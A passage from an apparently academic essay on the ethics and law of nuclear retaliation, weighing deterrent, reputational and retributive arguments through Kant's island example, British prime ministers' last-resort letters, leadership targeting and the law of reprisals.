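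This argument differs from the reputational one, although both concern deterring later attacks. The destroyed state would gain nothing, so it would be killing people for the benefit of third parties. Observers also could not use the retaliation to predict what that state would do next, so they would have to treat it as evidence about how nuclear states in general behave. The historical evidence suggests that such lessons carry less weight in situations unlike the original one. The Soviet leaders Hopf studied did not infer from American retreats in the Third World that the United States would abandon Europe, even though both cases involved the same country.

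Scanlan asked whether a war that killed 100 million Americans and 125 million Russians could be preferable to one that killed only the Americans. Suppose a later war between two other nuclear states would also kill 225 million people. For retaliation to save as many lives as it took, the lesson of retaliating would have to lower the chance of that later war by 125/225, or about 56 percentage points. If the chance was only one in five to begin with, even removing it entirely would fall well short.

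A smaller retaliation would not have to prevent as many future deaths to be justified. Scanlan proposed an automatic system that would destroy only Moscow and Leningrad, which by his figures had about 18 million inhabitants. A later war that followed the same pattern would kill 118 million, so the retaliation would save as many lives as it took, on average, if it lowered the chance of such a war by about 15 percentage points. If that chance were one in five, the retaliation would still have to remove three quarters of it. Scanlan did not use this argument to defend his proposal. He wanted to remove the option of holding back because he could find no adequate reason for a person to retaliate after an attack.

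The example-setting argument has some force because nobody has ever attacked a nuclear-armed state with nuclear weapons, so the first response would be the only evidence of how such a state responds. An observer with no idea how likely retaliation is might treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. By Bayes' rule, that observer would put the chance of retaliation next time at two thirds after seeing retaliation and one third after seeing restraint.

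A gap that wide need not change anyone's behaviour. An attacker who would gain 1 from an unanswered attack and lose 100 if the victim retaliated should hold back whenever the chance of retaliation is above 1/101, or about 1%, so a chance of one third is more than enough. *Is Nuclear Deterrence Ethical and Legal?*, an essay on the laws of war and nuclear targeting, argues more generally that deterrence can work on a risk that is "quite small". One destroyed state's restraint would hardly convince other governments that the risk had vanished.

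They might learn something worse, that a nuclear attack had benefited the attacker. Scanlan also rejected the argument that retaliation could at least keep the Soviet Union from dominating the world afterwards, because he thought the political and environmental consequences of destroying it were unpredictable. However, he was writing about two superpowers, and that premise is out of date. Nye's *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* counts nine states with nuclear weapons. A war between two of them could leave several others that still depended on deterrence, so more states might learn from the outcome than Scanlan expected.

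Nye's own standard is nonetheless hard for this argument to meet. When a good result depends on a long chain of uncertain events, he requires a reasonable prospect of success before anyone acts. Retaliation would kill people within the hour, but for it to deter a later attack, leaders elsewhere would have to survive the war's effects and still have rivals they might attack. They would then have to conclude that a different victim would respond as this one had, and give up an attack they would otherwise have launched.

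### When the defender survives

Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that people who relied on threats of annihilation had nothing to say about smaller attacks. He meant an attack "confined enough to leave us an obvious continuing stake in survival". A defender in that position has allies who are watching, will face later opponents and may need to prevent a second attack within days. It also has cities that the attacker can still destroy.

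Sagan's *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* describes a secret war game in which the Obama administration played out such a case. In the game, Russia fired a single nuclear missile at a NATO air base in the Baltic states. One group of officials, including Avril Haines and Colin Kahl, ordered a conventional strike on Russian forces, presumably at the base that had launched the missile. A more senior group preferred to fire nuclear weapons at military targets in Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack. Sagan thinks the first group had the better strategy.

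Counter-retaliation explains much of the difficulty. The defender finds c by taking the direct loss from responding and adding the chance of a further strike multiplied by the damage that strike would do. The figures below are invented, with that damage set at 300.

| Response | Direct loss | Chance of counter-retaliation | Total expected loss | Later losses prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
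| None | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conventional strike | 5 | 2% | 11 | 32 | 21 |
| Nuclear strike | 2 | 10% | 32 | 40 | 8 |

The nuclear strike passes the break-even rule because it prevents losses of 40 at an expected loss of 32. It is still the wrong choice on these figures, because choosing it over the conventional strike prevents only another 8 in later losses and adds 21 to the expected loss. The rule compares punishing with doing nothing, so a defender with several possible punishments also has to compare them with one another.

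The ranking reverses if the conventional strike would prevent less than 19, a little under half of what the nuclear strike prevents. So the choice depends on how much of the nuclear strike's deterrent effect a conventional strike would have, and on how much more likely a nuclear strike is to provoke another attack, but nobody has good evidence about either.

Weiner discusses the second uncertainty in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*. A limited strike is supposed to hurt the enemy enough to stop it, but not so much that it strikes back, and she asks where the line lies. A graduated threat leaves very little room for mistakes about what the enemy values, unlike a threat to destroy a whole society. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, had tried to work out plans for limited strikes with his NATO colleagues. In Anderson's interview with him, *The Lion in Winter*, he recalled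 that they could never agree on how they might use the weapons. He had also come to think that electromagnetic pulses from the first explosions would make it impossible to control what followed.

Choosing Belarus looks like an attempt to use a nuclear weapon while limiting this danger, since no warhead would land on Russian soil. But later attackers might then conclude that the United States will answer a nuclear strike by hitting a country other than the attacker, which would do little to deter them.

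### Answering in kind or holding back

A government might reply with a nuclear weapon because it fears what others would learn from a milder response. If Russia destroyed a base with one warhead and lost only some aircraft and launchers to the counterattack, other nuclear states could conclude that winning a war with a single warhead was worth such losses. A conventional counterattack would not deter a state that had planned for one from the start. And if the attacker is deciding whether to fire a second missile, the defender can't wait for a reputation to form over several crises.

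The reply might be nuclear but not massive. The Carnegie Endowment's *Do Unto Others* (2013) proposed that American retaliation for nuclear first use should aim to destroy the adversary's military and security apparatus. Sagan also prefers military and leadership targets to cities, partly because dictators may care more about their power and their own lives than about their civilians. If he is right, such a strike would do more to deter later dictators than a larger one against a city. But *Is Nuclear Deterrence Ethical and Legal?* points out that if the enemy's government no longer exists, nobody is left to end the war.

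The argument for restraint also concerns later opponents. Nye notes that the norm against using nuclear weapons had lasted seventy-seven years when he was writing. He calls himself an "institutional consequentialist", meaning that he counts long-term damage to rules and institutions among the consequences of an act. In the Baltic case, this is a reason against a nuclear reply. Two governments would have used nuclear weapons within a few days, one of them in the name of order, and the next government to consider using them would find the idea less shocking.

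A nuclear reply enforces the norm against using nuclear weapons if people understand it as a rule against first use, but is a second breach if they understand it as a rule against any use. The attacker has already damaged the norm in either case, and a weak response could damage it further by letting the attack succeed. The case for restraint is therefore strongest when the defender has a conventional reply severe enough to make the attack clearly fail, and much weaker when restraint means doing nothing.

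Sagan and the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis propose a rule that would usually produce the same result. Under their "nuclear necessity principle", the American military would not plan to use a nuclear weapon on any target that conventional weapons could effectively destroy. For the few remaining targets, it would use the lowest possible yield. A critic told Sagan privately that this would weaken deterrence by reducing collateral damage. Sagan answered that damage a government inflicts for the sake of deterrence isn't collateral, and that using a nuclear weapon for this purpose is illegal. This addresses the law but not the critic's prediction. Sagan's better reply to the prediction is that opponents may dismiss threats against whole populations as bluffs.

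The wording of a threat also affects what the defender can do without breaking its word. According to Sagan, the Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, warned that any North Korean use of nuclear weapons "will result in the end of that regime". This threat doesn't specify a weapon, so an American government could carry it out by removing the regime with conventional forces, and its reputation for honesty would not suffer. A government that had promised a nuclear response could not use only conventional forces and still keep its word.

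### An attack on an ally

When the attack is on an ally, the defender's reputation among its allies is also at stake. Nye argues that American protection of Japan and South Korea rests more on the troops stationed there than on nuclear weapons, because those troops would share the danger, creating what he calls a "community of fate". American garrisons in West Berlin were far too small to defend the city, but he thinks they were essential to deterring an attack on it. If he is right, allies judge the American promise to protect them largely by whether Americans are at risk beside them, so a conventional defence by those troops could reassure them even if no nuclear reply followed. But Nye is describing what reassures allies before an attack, and an ally that had just lost a city might want much more.

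Britain has also made such a promise. A defence ministry spokesperson, quoted in Antena 3's *Trei dintre cele patru submarine britanice care asigură descurajarea nucleară*, said that Britain was still the only European ally committed to using its nuclear deterrent in NATO's defence. A government can choose a smaller response only if it has suitable weapons. Researchers at Policy Exchange, a British think tank, urged the government to explore a "sub-strategic" alternative to the Trident missiles on its submarines, according to City AM's *Nuclear deterrent strategy ‘no longer fit for purpose’*. Such a system would give Britain more options after a limited attack, but it might also make a nuclear reply more likely by making it easier to contemplate.

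### Which reasons look forward

Defenders of retaliation often fail to distinguish between their reasons for it. One way to separate these reasons is to suppose that the attacker has no weapons left and that nobody else will ever learn of the response. Forward-looking reasons then disappear, while retributive ones remain.

Sagan would have the United States respond to a cyber or biological attack by using conventional weapons to destroy the perpetrators or their capabilities. The purpose would be to prevent a second attack "rather than to seek revenge through nuclear retaliation". This reason for striking would not apply if no second attack were possible.

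Belligerent reprisal is harder to classify. Sagan describes it as the idea that a state may attack enemy civilians because the enemy has attacked its own, and he wants the American government to renounce it. Lawyers have traditionally justified reprisals as a way to make an enemy follow the rules again, which is a forward-looking purpose. Final retaliation cannot serve that purpose, because the enemy has already finished what it set out to do. The only remaining reason is that the enemy did the same to us, and whether that can justify retaliation depends on who would die and what they deserve.

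The physicist Michael May, writing in Roberts's collection *Morality and Nuclear Weapons* (2023), holds that most moral principles allow people to endanger lives only to safeguard survival and freedom. A reply that stopped a second strike on the Baltic states could pass that test. Final retaliation can't safeguard the survival of a destroyed state, so it could pass only by protecting the survival or freedom of others, and Scanlan's doubts apply to that claim.

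### What leaders have said they would do

Each new British prime minister has to face this decision in advance, by handwriting four identical letters, one to the commander of each nuclear-armed submarine. A commander may open the letter only if a nuclear attack has killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to stand in. Il Post described the procedure in *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), when Andy Burnham was preparing to write his letters. Military officials bring drafts, which the prime minister can use or ignore. When a prime minister leaves office, the old letters are destroyed unopened.

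Scholars cited by Il Post think there are four main choices: to retaliate, to hold back, to follow an ally's instructions, or to leave the decision to the commander. The list is not official. Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* that the Ministry of Defence, answering a freedom of information request, said it held no information on the options.

If the submarine were handed to an ally, such as the United States, the reputational argument would apply again, because the American president would have later opponents to deter. But the president might reasonably ask why American cities should be exposed to counter-retaliation to carry out a British threat.

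Only one prime minister, James Callaghan (1976 to 1979), has put his decision on the record. He said that the weapons had value only as a deterrent, but that if he had felt it necessary to use them, "then I would have done it", and that if he had lived, he could never have forgiven himself. The New Statesman takes his words from *The Human Button*, a 2008 BBC radio documentary. Healey, whom Harold Wilson had chosen as one of his alternates, told the same programme that he had needed to make people think he would use the weapons but in practice would not have done so. Arms Control Wonk's *Trident on the Radio* (2008) also reported Healey's answer. Articles online attribute a similar refusal to John Major, Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, but the New Statesman could not establish where those claims came from.

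Healey's explanation shows why statements made in office reveal so little. Ministers have the same reason to say they would retaliate whether or not they would, so hearing them say it should barely change anyone's estimate of what they would do. A refusal is more informative because it weakens the deterrent. Callaghan and Healey both spoke long after leaving office, when they had less reason to mislead an enemy but also no attack to respond to. Their statements show that two senior members of the same party, with access to the same secrets, could reach opposite conclusions, but not what either man would have done after his country had been destroyed.

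Callaghan did not explain what would have made retaliation necessary. His reason might have been to stop further attacks, to keep his word or to punish the guilty, and each of those would need a different defence.

The letters are even less useful as evidence, but their secrecy makes a bluff easier. An opponent cannot read them before attacking, so a prime minister can write "do not retaliate" without weakening deterrence, as long as nobody finds out. Spies and leaks, which ruled out a bluff for Kavka's nation N, are much less likely to expose a handwritten letter kept in a safe with the drafts shredded. Michael Quinlan, the British official who did most to develop the case for the country's deterrent, thought deterrence required "no more than a refusal to rule out all possibility of use". He also doubted that thousands of people would go on preparing for something they knew their government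 had ruled out, so the bluff would have to deceive the submarine's crew as well.

Even a letter ordering retaliation would not guarantee that it happened. Frank Cooper, formerly the most senior civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, said in a radio series reviewed in The Spectator (2000) that a prime minister can only authorise a nuclear strike, and an officer has to give the order.

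## Judging whether the punishment is deserved

Suppose a submarine officer receives an order to retaliate after an attack has destroyed Britain. Firing cannot deter another attack on Britain, but retributivists think that what the attackers did can be reason enough to fire. Kroon describes the objection that no truly moral person could be ready to retaliate so senselessly. A retributivist can reply that the retaliation, though it prevents nothing, has a purpose, which is to make sure that mass murderers do not escape punishment.

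### Kant's island

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant imagined an island society whose members agree to disband and scatter across the world. He held that before they leave they must execute the last murderer in their prison, so that he gets what his deed deserves. If they let him go, Kant thought, they would share the guilt for the murder.

Kant's example removes the benefits that punishment usually brings. The islanders will never live together again, so the execution can't protect their society, and nobody will stay behind to learn from it. In the break-even rule, n would be zero, so reputation would give no reason to carry out the execution. Kant thought the islanders' duty was as strong as ever, because it came from what the murderer had done.

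Nuclear war seems to strengthen the argument. If one murder creates a debt that the islanders must settle before they leave, killing tens of millions of people should create a far larger one. Even Kavka counted punishing the leaders responsible as a reason for final retaliation. Many people would feel it was very wrong for those leaders to live out their lives in comfort, even if they never harmed anyone again.

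A critic can share that feeling without trusting it. In ordinary life, letting a murderer go does endanger people, and the sense that he must not escape may persist even in a hypothetical case where he poses no danger. Kavka similarly explained the appeal of following through on threats as a habit learned where threats are repeated. To the critic, the execution on the island is an unnecessary death that benefits nobody. Kant's example makes this disagreement very clear but can't settle it.

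Retributivists also disagree about how much desert demands. Kant thought the islanders had a duty to punish, so on his view the loss of 10 in the first table of payoffs would not excuse a defender who held back. On a more moderate view, desert makes punishment permissible, and a government may spare the offender if punishing would bring too great a loss. Others treat desert only as a limit. They hold that no innocent person should suffer and no guilty person should suffer more than their guilt warrants, but that the reason for punishing must be some future benefit. Justifying retaliation by a destroyed state requires something close to Kant's view, since the retaliation would bring no future benefit.

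### Applying the conditions to the three cases

Kant's example is unusually simple because the murderer is guilty and already in prison, the islanders have authority over him, and they can execute him without hurting anyone else. Retributivists generally insist on conditions like these: the person punished must be guilty of a wrong, the penalty must be in proportion to it, whoever imposes the penalty must have the standing to do so, and the penalty must fall on the guilty person rather than on others. Kavka lists three ways retaliation could be wrong, each matching one of these conditions: the wrongdoer might be insane, the retaliation might be out of proportion, or it might seriously harm other people.

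The neighbour that tests a missile may not meet the condition of guilt. It has defied a threat, but one government has no general right to give another orders, so defiance is not in itself a wrong. Warning the neighbour beforehand does not obviously change this. Farrell (1990), in *The Justification of Deterrent Violence*, points out that it is unclear how warning someone that we will harm her affects whether we may do so once she ignores it. A robber who says "your money or your life" has also given a warning, but that does not entitle him to shoot. If the test broke a treaty, the neighbour has done wrong, but the other parties to the treaty have as much standing to punish it as the government that made the threat.

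Sanctions also have to fall on the people responsible. A general embargo hurts workers who had no say in the test, while freezing the foreign bank accounts of the officials who ordered it comes much closer to punishing the guilty. The narrower measure may have less effect on the neighbour's economy and on other states that are watching. The sanctions that do most for a government's reputation could therefore be the hardest to justify as retribution.

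Guilt is easier to establish when an army seizes part of an ally's territory, because taking land by force is plainly wrong. The defender also has better standing to punish, since the victim has asked for its help, although it is still judging a dispute in which it has taken sides. But the people who get hurt may not be the guilty ones. The ministers who ordered the invasion are in their capital, and the soldiers holding the seized territory may be conscripts. Driving those soldiers out is defence, so they don't have to deserve it. If the defender instead bombs a barracks elsewhere in the attacker's country as punishment, it needs to show that the soldiers there deserve to die for an invasion they took no part in.

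The leaders who provoked final retaliation would be among the guiltiest people in history if they ordered the attack deliberately. But they might have reacted to a false alarm, or a subordinate might have launched without permission. Kant's islanders had time to establish who the murderer was, but a commander as ignorant as the one Lewis describes is poorly placed to judge anyone's state of mind.

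Retaliation is also hard to justify as proportionate punishment, which compares what an offender did with what that offender suffers. Killing thirty million people in return for thirty million looks proportionate when a nation is treated as the offender. But a leader who has killed thirty million people can be put to death only once, and the deaths of his subjects are not part of his punishment. Some governments do not promise even to keep the numbers equal. Pakistan's former nuclear planning chief, Khalid Kidwai, has described a doctrine of "quid pro quo, plus" towards India. Dill and Sagan, in *Law, Ethics, and Nuclear Weapons*, think this may imply a disproportionate response.

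It is also doubtful whether the retaliators have standing to punish. Kant's islanders carry out the execution while they are still a society, whereas in final retaliation the society has ended before the punishment begins. John Locke, however, thought that anybody may punish a crime where no government exists. On that view, the submarine's crew would have standing as human beings, even if they no longer had it as servants of a state. They would still need a way to punish the guilty without killing everyone around them.

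### Vengeance that falls on the attacker's victims

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Lewis objects to nuclear vengeance because it would be "almost entirely off target". A small part would fall on the enemy leaders and their loyal followers, but most would fall on people who obeyed those leaders out of fear, whom Lewis regards as the enemy's victims. He thinks this is as true of people in Moscow as of people in Warsaw and Prague. He does not object to vengefulness itself, which he describes as inseparable from loving one's country, and he says that he could not reproach an Afghan patriot who set out to avenge his countrymen.

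President Truman's announcement about Hiroshima shows how easily a leader can pass over the question of whether the people punished are guilty. Dill and Sagan quote him saying that America had used the bomb against "those who attacked us without warning at Pearl Harbor" and against those who had starved, beaten and executed American prisoners. Some Japanese commanders and guards had done those things, but the bomb killed mostly other people, including children who had been babies when the war began. Truman also claimed that the bomb had saved thousands of American lives, a forward-looking argument that doesn't depend on anyone in Hiroshima deserving to die.

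Lewis thought his objection would be much weaker if the target were a popular democracy. If most citizens support their government and accept some responsibility for what it does, vengeance would fall mostly on people who share responsibility, though it would still harm infants. This seems to put Soviet officers preparing to retaliate against the United States in a better moral position than their American counterparts, a conclusion he found distressing. He avoided it by arguing that American officers intend to retaliate only if it might do some good, so they do not intend useless vengeance.

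The remark still concedes too much. Suppose 78% of a democracy's population are old enough to vote, 65% of those do, and 55% of the voters choose the governing party. Then only about 28% of the population voted for the government, and they may have been voting on taxes or schools. Lewis's test is broader than voting, since people can accept responsibility for a government they voted against. But being willing to share the blame for a decision is very different from making it, and leaders would plan a surprise nuclear attack in secret. Few retributivists would think that people who vote for a party deserve death for whatever its leaders later do.

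Kenny (1985), in *The Logic of Deterrence*, sees little moral difference between the side that strikes first and the side that strikes back, because two wrongs do not make a right. A retributivist will answer that this assumes retaliation is wrong, which is what Kenny needs to prove. A hangman and a murderer both kill, but if the murderer deserves to hang, only the murderer has done wrong. This answer holds for the leaders who ordered the attack, but not for the other people the retaliation kills. Because of those deaths, Kenny is right that the retaliator also commits a terrible wrong, even if he was provoked and the first attacker was not.

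Attacking a whole group is rational for Kavka's avenger, who wants the offender to suffer and doesn't care about the others, but it is still immoral. The avenger may be right that the offender deserves to suffer, but he ignores what the others deserve, which a consistent retributivist can't do. The principle that people should be treated according to their own conduct gives him a reason to punish the offender, but it also protects everyone in the group who did nothing, and so gives him a much stronger reason not to attack the group. For the same reason, Kavka describes someone who puts retribution ahead of the vital interests of innocent people as giving grossly mistaken weights to the reasons involved.

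### From a right to threaten to a right to punish

Some philosophers have tried to justify carrying out a threat without relying on Kant's claim that guilty people ought to suffer. In *The Right to Threaten and the Right to Punish* (1985), Warren Quinn argued that the right to threaten punishment comes first, as part of people's right to protect themselves, and that the right to punish follows from it. Most people assume the reverse, that a state may threaten criminals with prison because it would be entitled to imprison them.

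Quinn's argument uses an imaginary machine that detects an assault and then automatically injures the attacker. People may put up a dangerous fence to keep attackers out, and Quinn thought they could also protect themselves with such a machine, provided that would-be attackers know about it. Someone who attacks anyway has no grounds for complaint when the machine injures him. Quinn then argued that punishment by human beings is similar enough to be justified in the same way. If he is right, the protection that a threat offered beforehand is enough to justify carrying it out after it has failed, even if doing so brings no new benefit.

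Reasoning about machines may not apply to people, because a machine cannot reconsider. Kavka notes that an automatic retaliator has no intentions. The person who installs one intends to prevent an attack and accepts a risk that the machine will do something terrible. Whether that risk is acceptable depends largely on how likely the terrible outcome is and what the machine prevents. An officer ordered to launch after an attack must decide whether to kill people, rather than whether to risk their deaths to prevent an attack.

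Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, agrees with Quinn that either the threat and its execution are both justified or neither is. If a threat is legitimate, he argues, carrying it out needs no separate justification. But he thinks it impermissible to intend to kill civilians, even conditionally, so on his view the nuclear threat was not legitimate. Kavka and Lewis judge the threat and the retaliation separately. All three positions leave retaliation against civilians unjustified.

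Quinn's machine injures only the attacker, which limits the scope of his argument. If a right to threaten always came with a right to carry out the threat, a state entitled to practise nuclear deterrence would also be entitled to retaliate. Quinn tried to avoid this conclusion. The obvious way to do so is to say that a right of self-protection allows people to threaten harm to their attackers, and that a machine which injured an attacker's neighbours would need a different justification. Quinn's test could then allow a threat to freeze a guilty minister's assets but not a threat to burn his city.

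Quinn and Otsuka disagree about whether the argument can also appeal to deterrence at the moment of punishment. Otsuka (1996), in *Quinn on Punishment and Using Persons as Means*, reports that Quinn would not justify punishing an aggressor solely because it deterred other people, since that would use the aggressor as a means. Otsuka argues that the right of self-protection can itself justify such punishment. His view supports a defender who wants to punish an attacker to deter later opponents. But it doesn't help justify retaliation by a destroyed state, which has no future to protect.

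Farrell's defence of deterrent violence has the same limit. He starts from the principle that if someone's wrongdoing forces other people to choose between harming her and suffering harm themselves, they may let the harm fall on her. This explains ordinary self-defence, and Farrell extends it to violence that deters. In another paper, he credits Phillip Montague with a similar principle, published in 1983. The principle gives a surviving ally good reason to make the attacker's leaders bear the burden of preventing another invasion. But it applies only when wrongdoing forces a choice between harms, and there is no such choice when nobody's safety depends on retaliating.

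*Fortifying the Self-Defense Justification of Punishment* (Cogley, 2017) answers four objections that David Boonin raises against theories that justify punishment as self-defence. Boonin objects that such theories would justify punishing innocent people, would justify disproportionate punishment, would ignore mitigating excuses, and could not explain why we may harm offenders intentionally. Cogley thinks a suitably formulated theory can meet all four objections. If he is right, it would be hard to defend nuclear retaliation with such a theory, because most of what a nuclear counterattack would do is punish innocent people or punish disproportionately.

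### War as a form of punishment

Writers in the older just war tradition often treated war itself as a punishment for wrongdoing. David Luban's *War as Punishment* (2011) revisits and rejects this idea. A state that punishes by making war is judging its own case, so what it calls retribution is likely to be vengeance, which tends to exceed what the offence warrants. War also kills the wrong people, and Luban thinks it is an unsuitable form of punishment in any case.

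Some of these objections have partial answers. An international body such as the United Nations Security Council could decide whether a punishment was warranted and how severe it should be, which would reduce the bias and help to limit the punishment. A punitive war would still kill conscripts who did nothing to deserve it. A defender of punitive war might reply that ordinary wars do too, and that most people accept this when a country is defending itself. But a country may fight invading soldiers because of the danger they pose, whatever they deserve. A punitive war can be justified only by the soldiers' guilt, and most of them are not guilty of the decision to attack.

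John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez applied an even stricter standard to nuclear weapons in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). They argued that both threats to destroy a city in exchange for a lost one and final retaliation involve an intention to kill innocent people. They held that such killing is always wrong, whatever it might prevent, so governments must give up the deterrent even if this leaves them exposed. On this view, calling the retaliation a punishment doesn't justify it, because the people it kills are still innocent.

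The usual reply concerns making the threat. McMahan, in *Deterrence and Deontology*, rejects the argument that nuclear deterrence is wrong because it requires an intention to do wrong, although he thinks other strong arguments count against it. Like Kavka's defence of forming a terrible intention, this doesn't help a defender who now has to carry out the threat. McMahan thinks virtually every use of nuclear weapons that governments have contemplated, including limited ones, would either fail to discriminate between combatants and civilians or do disproportionate harm. Philosophers who disagree sharply about keeping a nuclear deterrent agree much more closely that using it for retribution would be wrong.

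### Aiming at leaders

If nuclear vengeance is objectionable because it hits the wrong people, a government could try to target those responsible instead. American policy moved in this direction during the Cold War. Robert McNamara's declared policy of 1964 included a threat to destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, but two decades later Caspar Weinberger said that the United States did not target population (National Institute for Public Policy, 2023). Weinberger wanted to threaten what Soviet leaders valued most, which he took to be themselves, their military power and their political control.

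The older approach had little to do with guilt, as British planning shows. Scottish CND's *Unacceptable Damage* (2012), a study by a campaign group opposed to nuclear weapons, reports that officials in the early 1970s assumed a city would stop functioning if an attack killed half of its people and severely damaged half of its buildings. In 1978 they lowered both figures to 40%. From 1976 to 1982, Britain could guarantee the required damage to Moscow only when it had two Polaris submarines at sea. For times when it had only one, planners chose five or ten other cities, which had no missile defences. Submarine maintenance schedules therefore partly determined which cities' people would be killed.

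In the early 1980s Britain moved from targeting the Soviet population to targeting the Soviet leadership. In *Distinction Without a Difference* (2025), Steve Fetter and Sébastien Philippe simulated the effects of both kinds of attack, using representative target lists they built from the Duff–Mason report, a 1978 British government study, and other archival sources. They estimated that an attack on the population would have killed 13 million civilians, while an attack on the leadership would have killed between 3 and 10 million and left large areas uninhabitable for decades.

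The figures allow a rough test of whether the punishment would have fallen on the guilty. Fetter and Philippe do not estimate how many of the dead would have been partly responsible for a Soviet attack, so the table below assumes 10,000, a deliberately high number.

| British target | Civilian deaths | Civilian deaths for each responsible person killed |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 13 million | 1,300 |
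| Leadership, high estimate | 10 million | 1,000 |
| Leadership, low estimate | 3 million | 300 |

William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Even the lowest estimate gives 3,000 innocent deaths for every ten guilty ones. Blackstone was also thinking of courts that convict people by mistake, whereas British planners knew that almost all the dead would be innocent.

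British officials defended the change partly by arguing that unintended civilian deaths are ethically easier to justify than deliberate ones. Fetter and Philippe reply that the scale of the harm undermines this claim, and that officials considered such casualties necessary for deterrence. If the deaths were meant to help frighten Soviet leaders, they were not really a side effect.

A thought experiment that Kavka takes from Dworkin helps to test whom a retaliatory strike is aimed at. One defender has a system that can only send incoming missiles back to where they came from. Another can send them anywhere, and chooses the attacker's cities. If the enemy moved its missile bases away from its cities, the first defender would accept that fewer civilians were in danger, even though this weakened deterrence. The second would go on aiming at the cities. The equivalent question for the British plans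 is what officials would have done if Soviet leaders had moved to bunkers in an empty part of Siberia. The officials were aiming at the leaders if they would have welcomed the chance to kill only them, but not if they would have added a city to make up for the lost casualties. Fetter and Philippe's evidence suggests that at least some officials would have regretted the lower death toll.

Dill and Sagan reject Fetter and Philippe's claim that Britain's change to leadership targeting made no moral or legal difference. They also point to a strategic reason for the change, which was British officials' bet that Soviet leaders cared more about their own lives and their control of society than about the lives of citizens. On the modelled figures, leadership targeting would have spared between 3 and 10 million people, so Dill and Sagan are right that it made a very large moral difference. But even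 on the lowest estimate of deaths, it comes nowhere near passing the test of whether those killed deserved to die. Sagan's own view that damage inflicted for the sake of deterrence isn't collateral also makes the British plans harder to defend legally.

The problem did not end with the Soviet Union. Fetter and Philippe repeated their analysis for present-day Russia and the current British arsenal and reached the same conclusions. Smaller and more accurate weapons might kill fewer civilians, but leaders tend to live and work in capital cities. North Korea applied the same idea in a 2022 law, under which an enemy attack that killed Kim Jong Un would automatically trigger a nuclear strike on hostile forces, including the place the attack came from and the command behind it. The law is probably meant to deter an attempt on his life, but its targets seem to be chosen for their responsibility for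 the attack. Striking a command centre in Seoul would endanger civilians in a city of about nine million people.

Another way to punish leaders is to put them on trial, as the Allies did in Nuremberg and Tokyo after the Second World War. A trial can establish guilt, fit the sentence to the crime and spare innocent people. Critics of those trials complained that the victors were judging the defeated, so even there it was disputed who had standing to punish. A retributivist may object that no court will ever get hold of the leaders of a victorious nuclear power, and that missiles are the only punishment available. The retributivist may well be right about that, but being unable to catch the guilty does not entitle anyone to kill the innocent people who live near them.

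### What the law of reprisals allows

Belligerent reprisals are acts that would normally break the laws of war, and a state may use them only to make an enemy stop breaking those laws. The enemy must have committed a serious violation first. The state should have tried other measures and given a warning, and the highest level of government should make the decision. The reprisal must be proportionate to the violation and must stop once the enemy complies.

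These rules resemble the conditions for deserved punishment, since both require a prior wrong and a proportionate response. But the law does not permit reprisals as revenge. It also doesn't require the people who suffer to be guilty, which is why reprisals have a bad history. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits reprisals against civilians. France joined the treaty in 2001 with a reservation that, as Dill and Sagan explain, preserves its right to use otherwise prohibited reprisals to protect its own civilians. Britain's similar reservation allows such reprisals only to compel an enemy to stop serious and deliberate attacks on civilians.

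Sanctions over a missile test fall outside this law, because the two countries are not at war. But the peacetime rules on countermeasures have a similar purpose, and allow a state to suspend its obligations only to induce another state to meet its own. If the neighbour has broken a treaty, the government could withhold benefits it owes until the neighbour complies, but not to punish the breach. When an army seizes an ally's territory, the defender can use force in collective self-defence without relying on reprisals. If that army began deliberately shelling towns, the defender could try to stop it by threatening a reprisal, which would normally be unlawful, but would have to end the reprisal when the shelling ended.

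After a massive nuclear attack, a commander could appeal to the law of reprisals only if they believed more missiles were coming. Even then, killing millions of civilians would have to be proportionate and a last resort, and the purpose would be to protect survivors rather than to give the attackers what they deserve.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered whether nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. It held, on its president's casting vote, that their use would generally be contrary to the laws of war, but that it could not reach a definite conclusion about "an extreme circumstance of self-defense" in which a state's survival was at stake. Judge Fleischhauer defended the exception by arguing that no legal system can demand the suicide of one of its subjects, while Judge Weeramantry thought nuclear weapons were illegal in any circumstances. Even the exception does little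 for a state that has already been destroyed, because retaliation can no longer protect its survival. The court said almost nothing about reprisals, except that they would have to be proportionate.

A promise never to use nuclear weapons first doesn't solve the legal problem either. Dill and Sagan think that officials in China and India rely on such promises to avoid difficult questions about what they would do after an attack, although retaliation has to comply with the law as much as first use does. The United States has gone further in applying legal principles to its plans. According to Dill and Sagan (2025), in *Creeds and Contestation*, the rules on distinguishing military targets from civilians and on proportionality now shape American nuclear targeting, but officials interpret those rules according to widely held but unproven beliefs about what deterrence requires. For instance, officials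 who believe that only the prospect of losing certain industries will deter an enemy have a motive to classify those industries as military.

Dill and Sagan warn that developments in international criminal law could also put individuals in legal jeopardy if they obey a launch order that takes no account of the law. A submarine officer with a dead prime minister's letter might doubt that any court could try the case, but would still be choosing whether to kill millions of people based on an order written before anyone knew who would attack, or why.

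## The wish for revenge as a source of credibility and of error

The submarine officer may have lost family in the attack and want revenge. An enemy who foresees such a wish may take the threat seriously and not attack at all, even if revenge justifies nothing. A shopkeeper with a violent temper may suffer few thefts, but that doesn't entitle him to beat a thief he catches. People also take the wish for revenge to justify firing, but this at best repeats the argument from desert, and fails with it when most of the dead would be innocent.

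### Why an enemy might count on revenge

In the first table of payoffs, the defender did 10 worse by carrying out the threat than by holding back. If hurting the attacker is worth 15 to the defender, its payoff is −45 if it punishes and −50 if it holds back, so it punishes. Kreps and Wilson simply assumed that a few defenders have such preferences. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, give a psychological reason to think that nearly everyone does.

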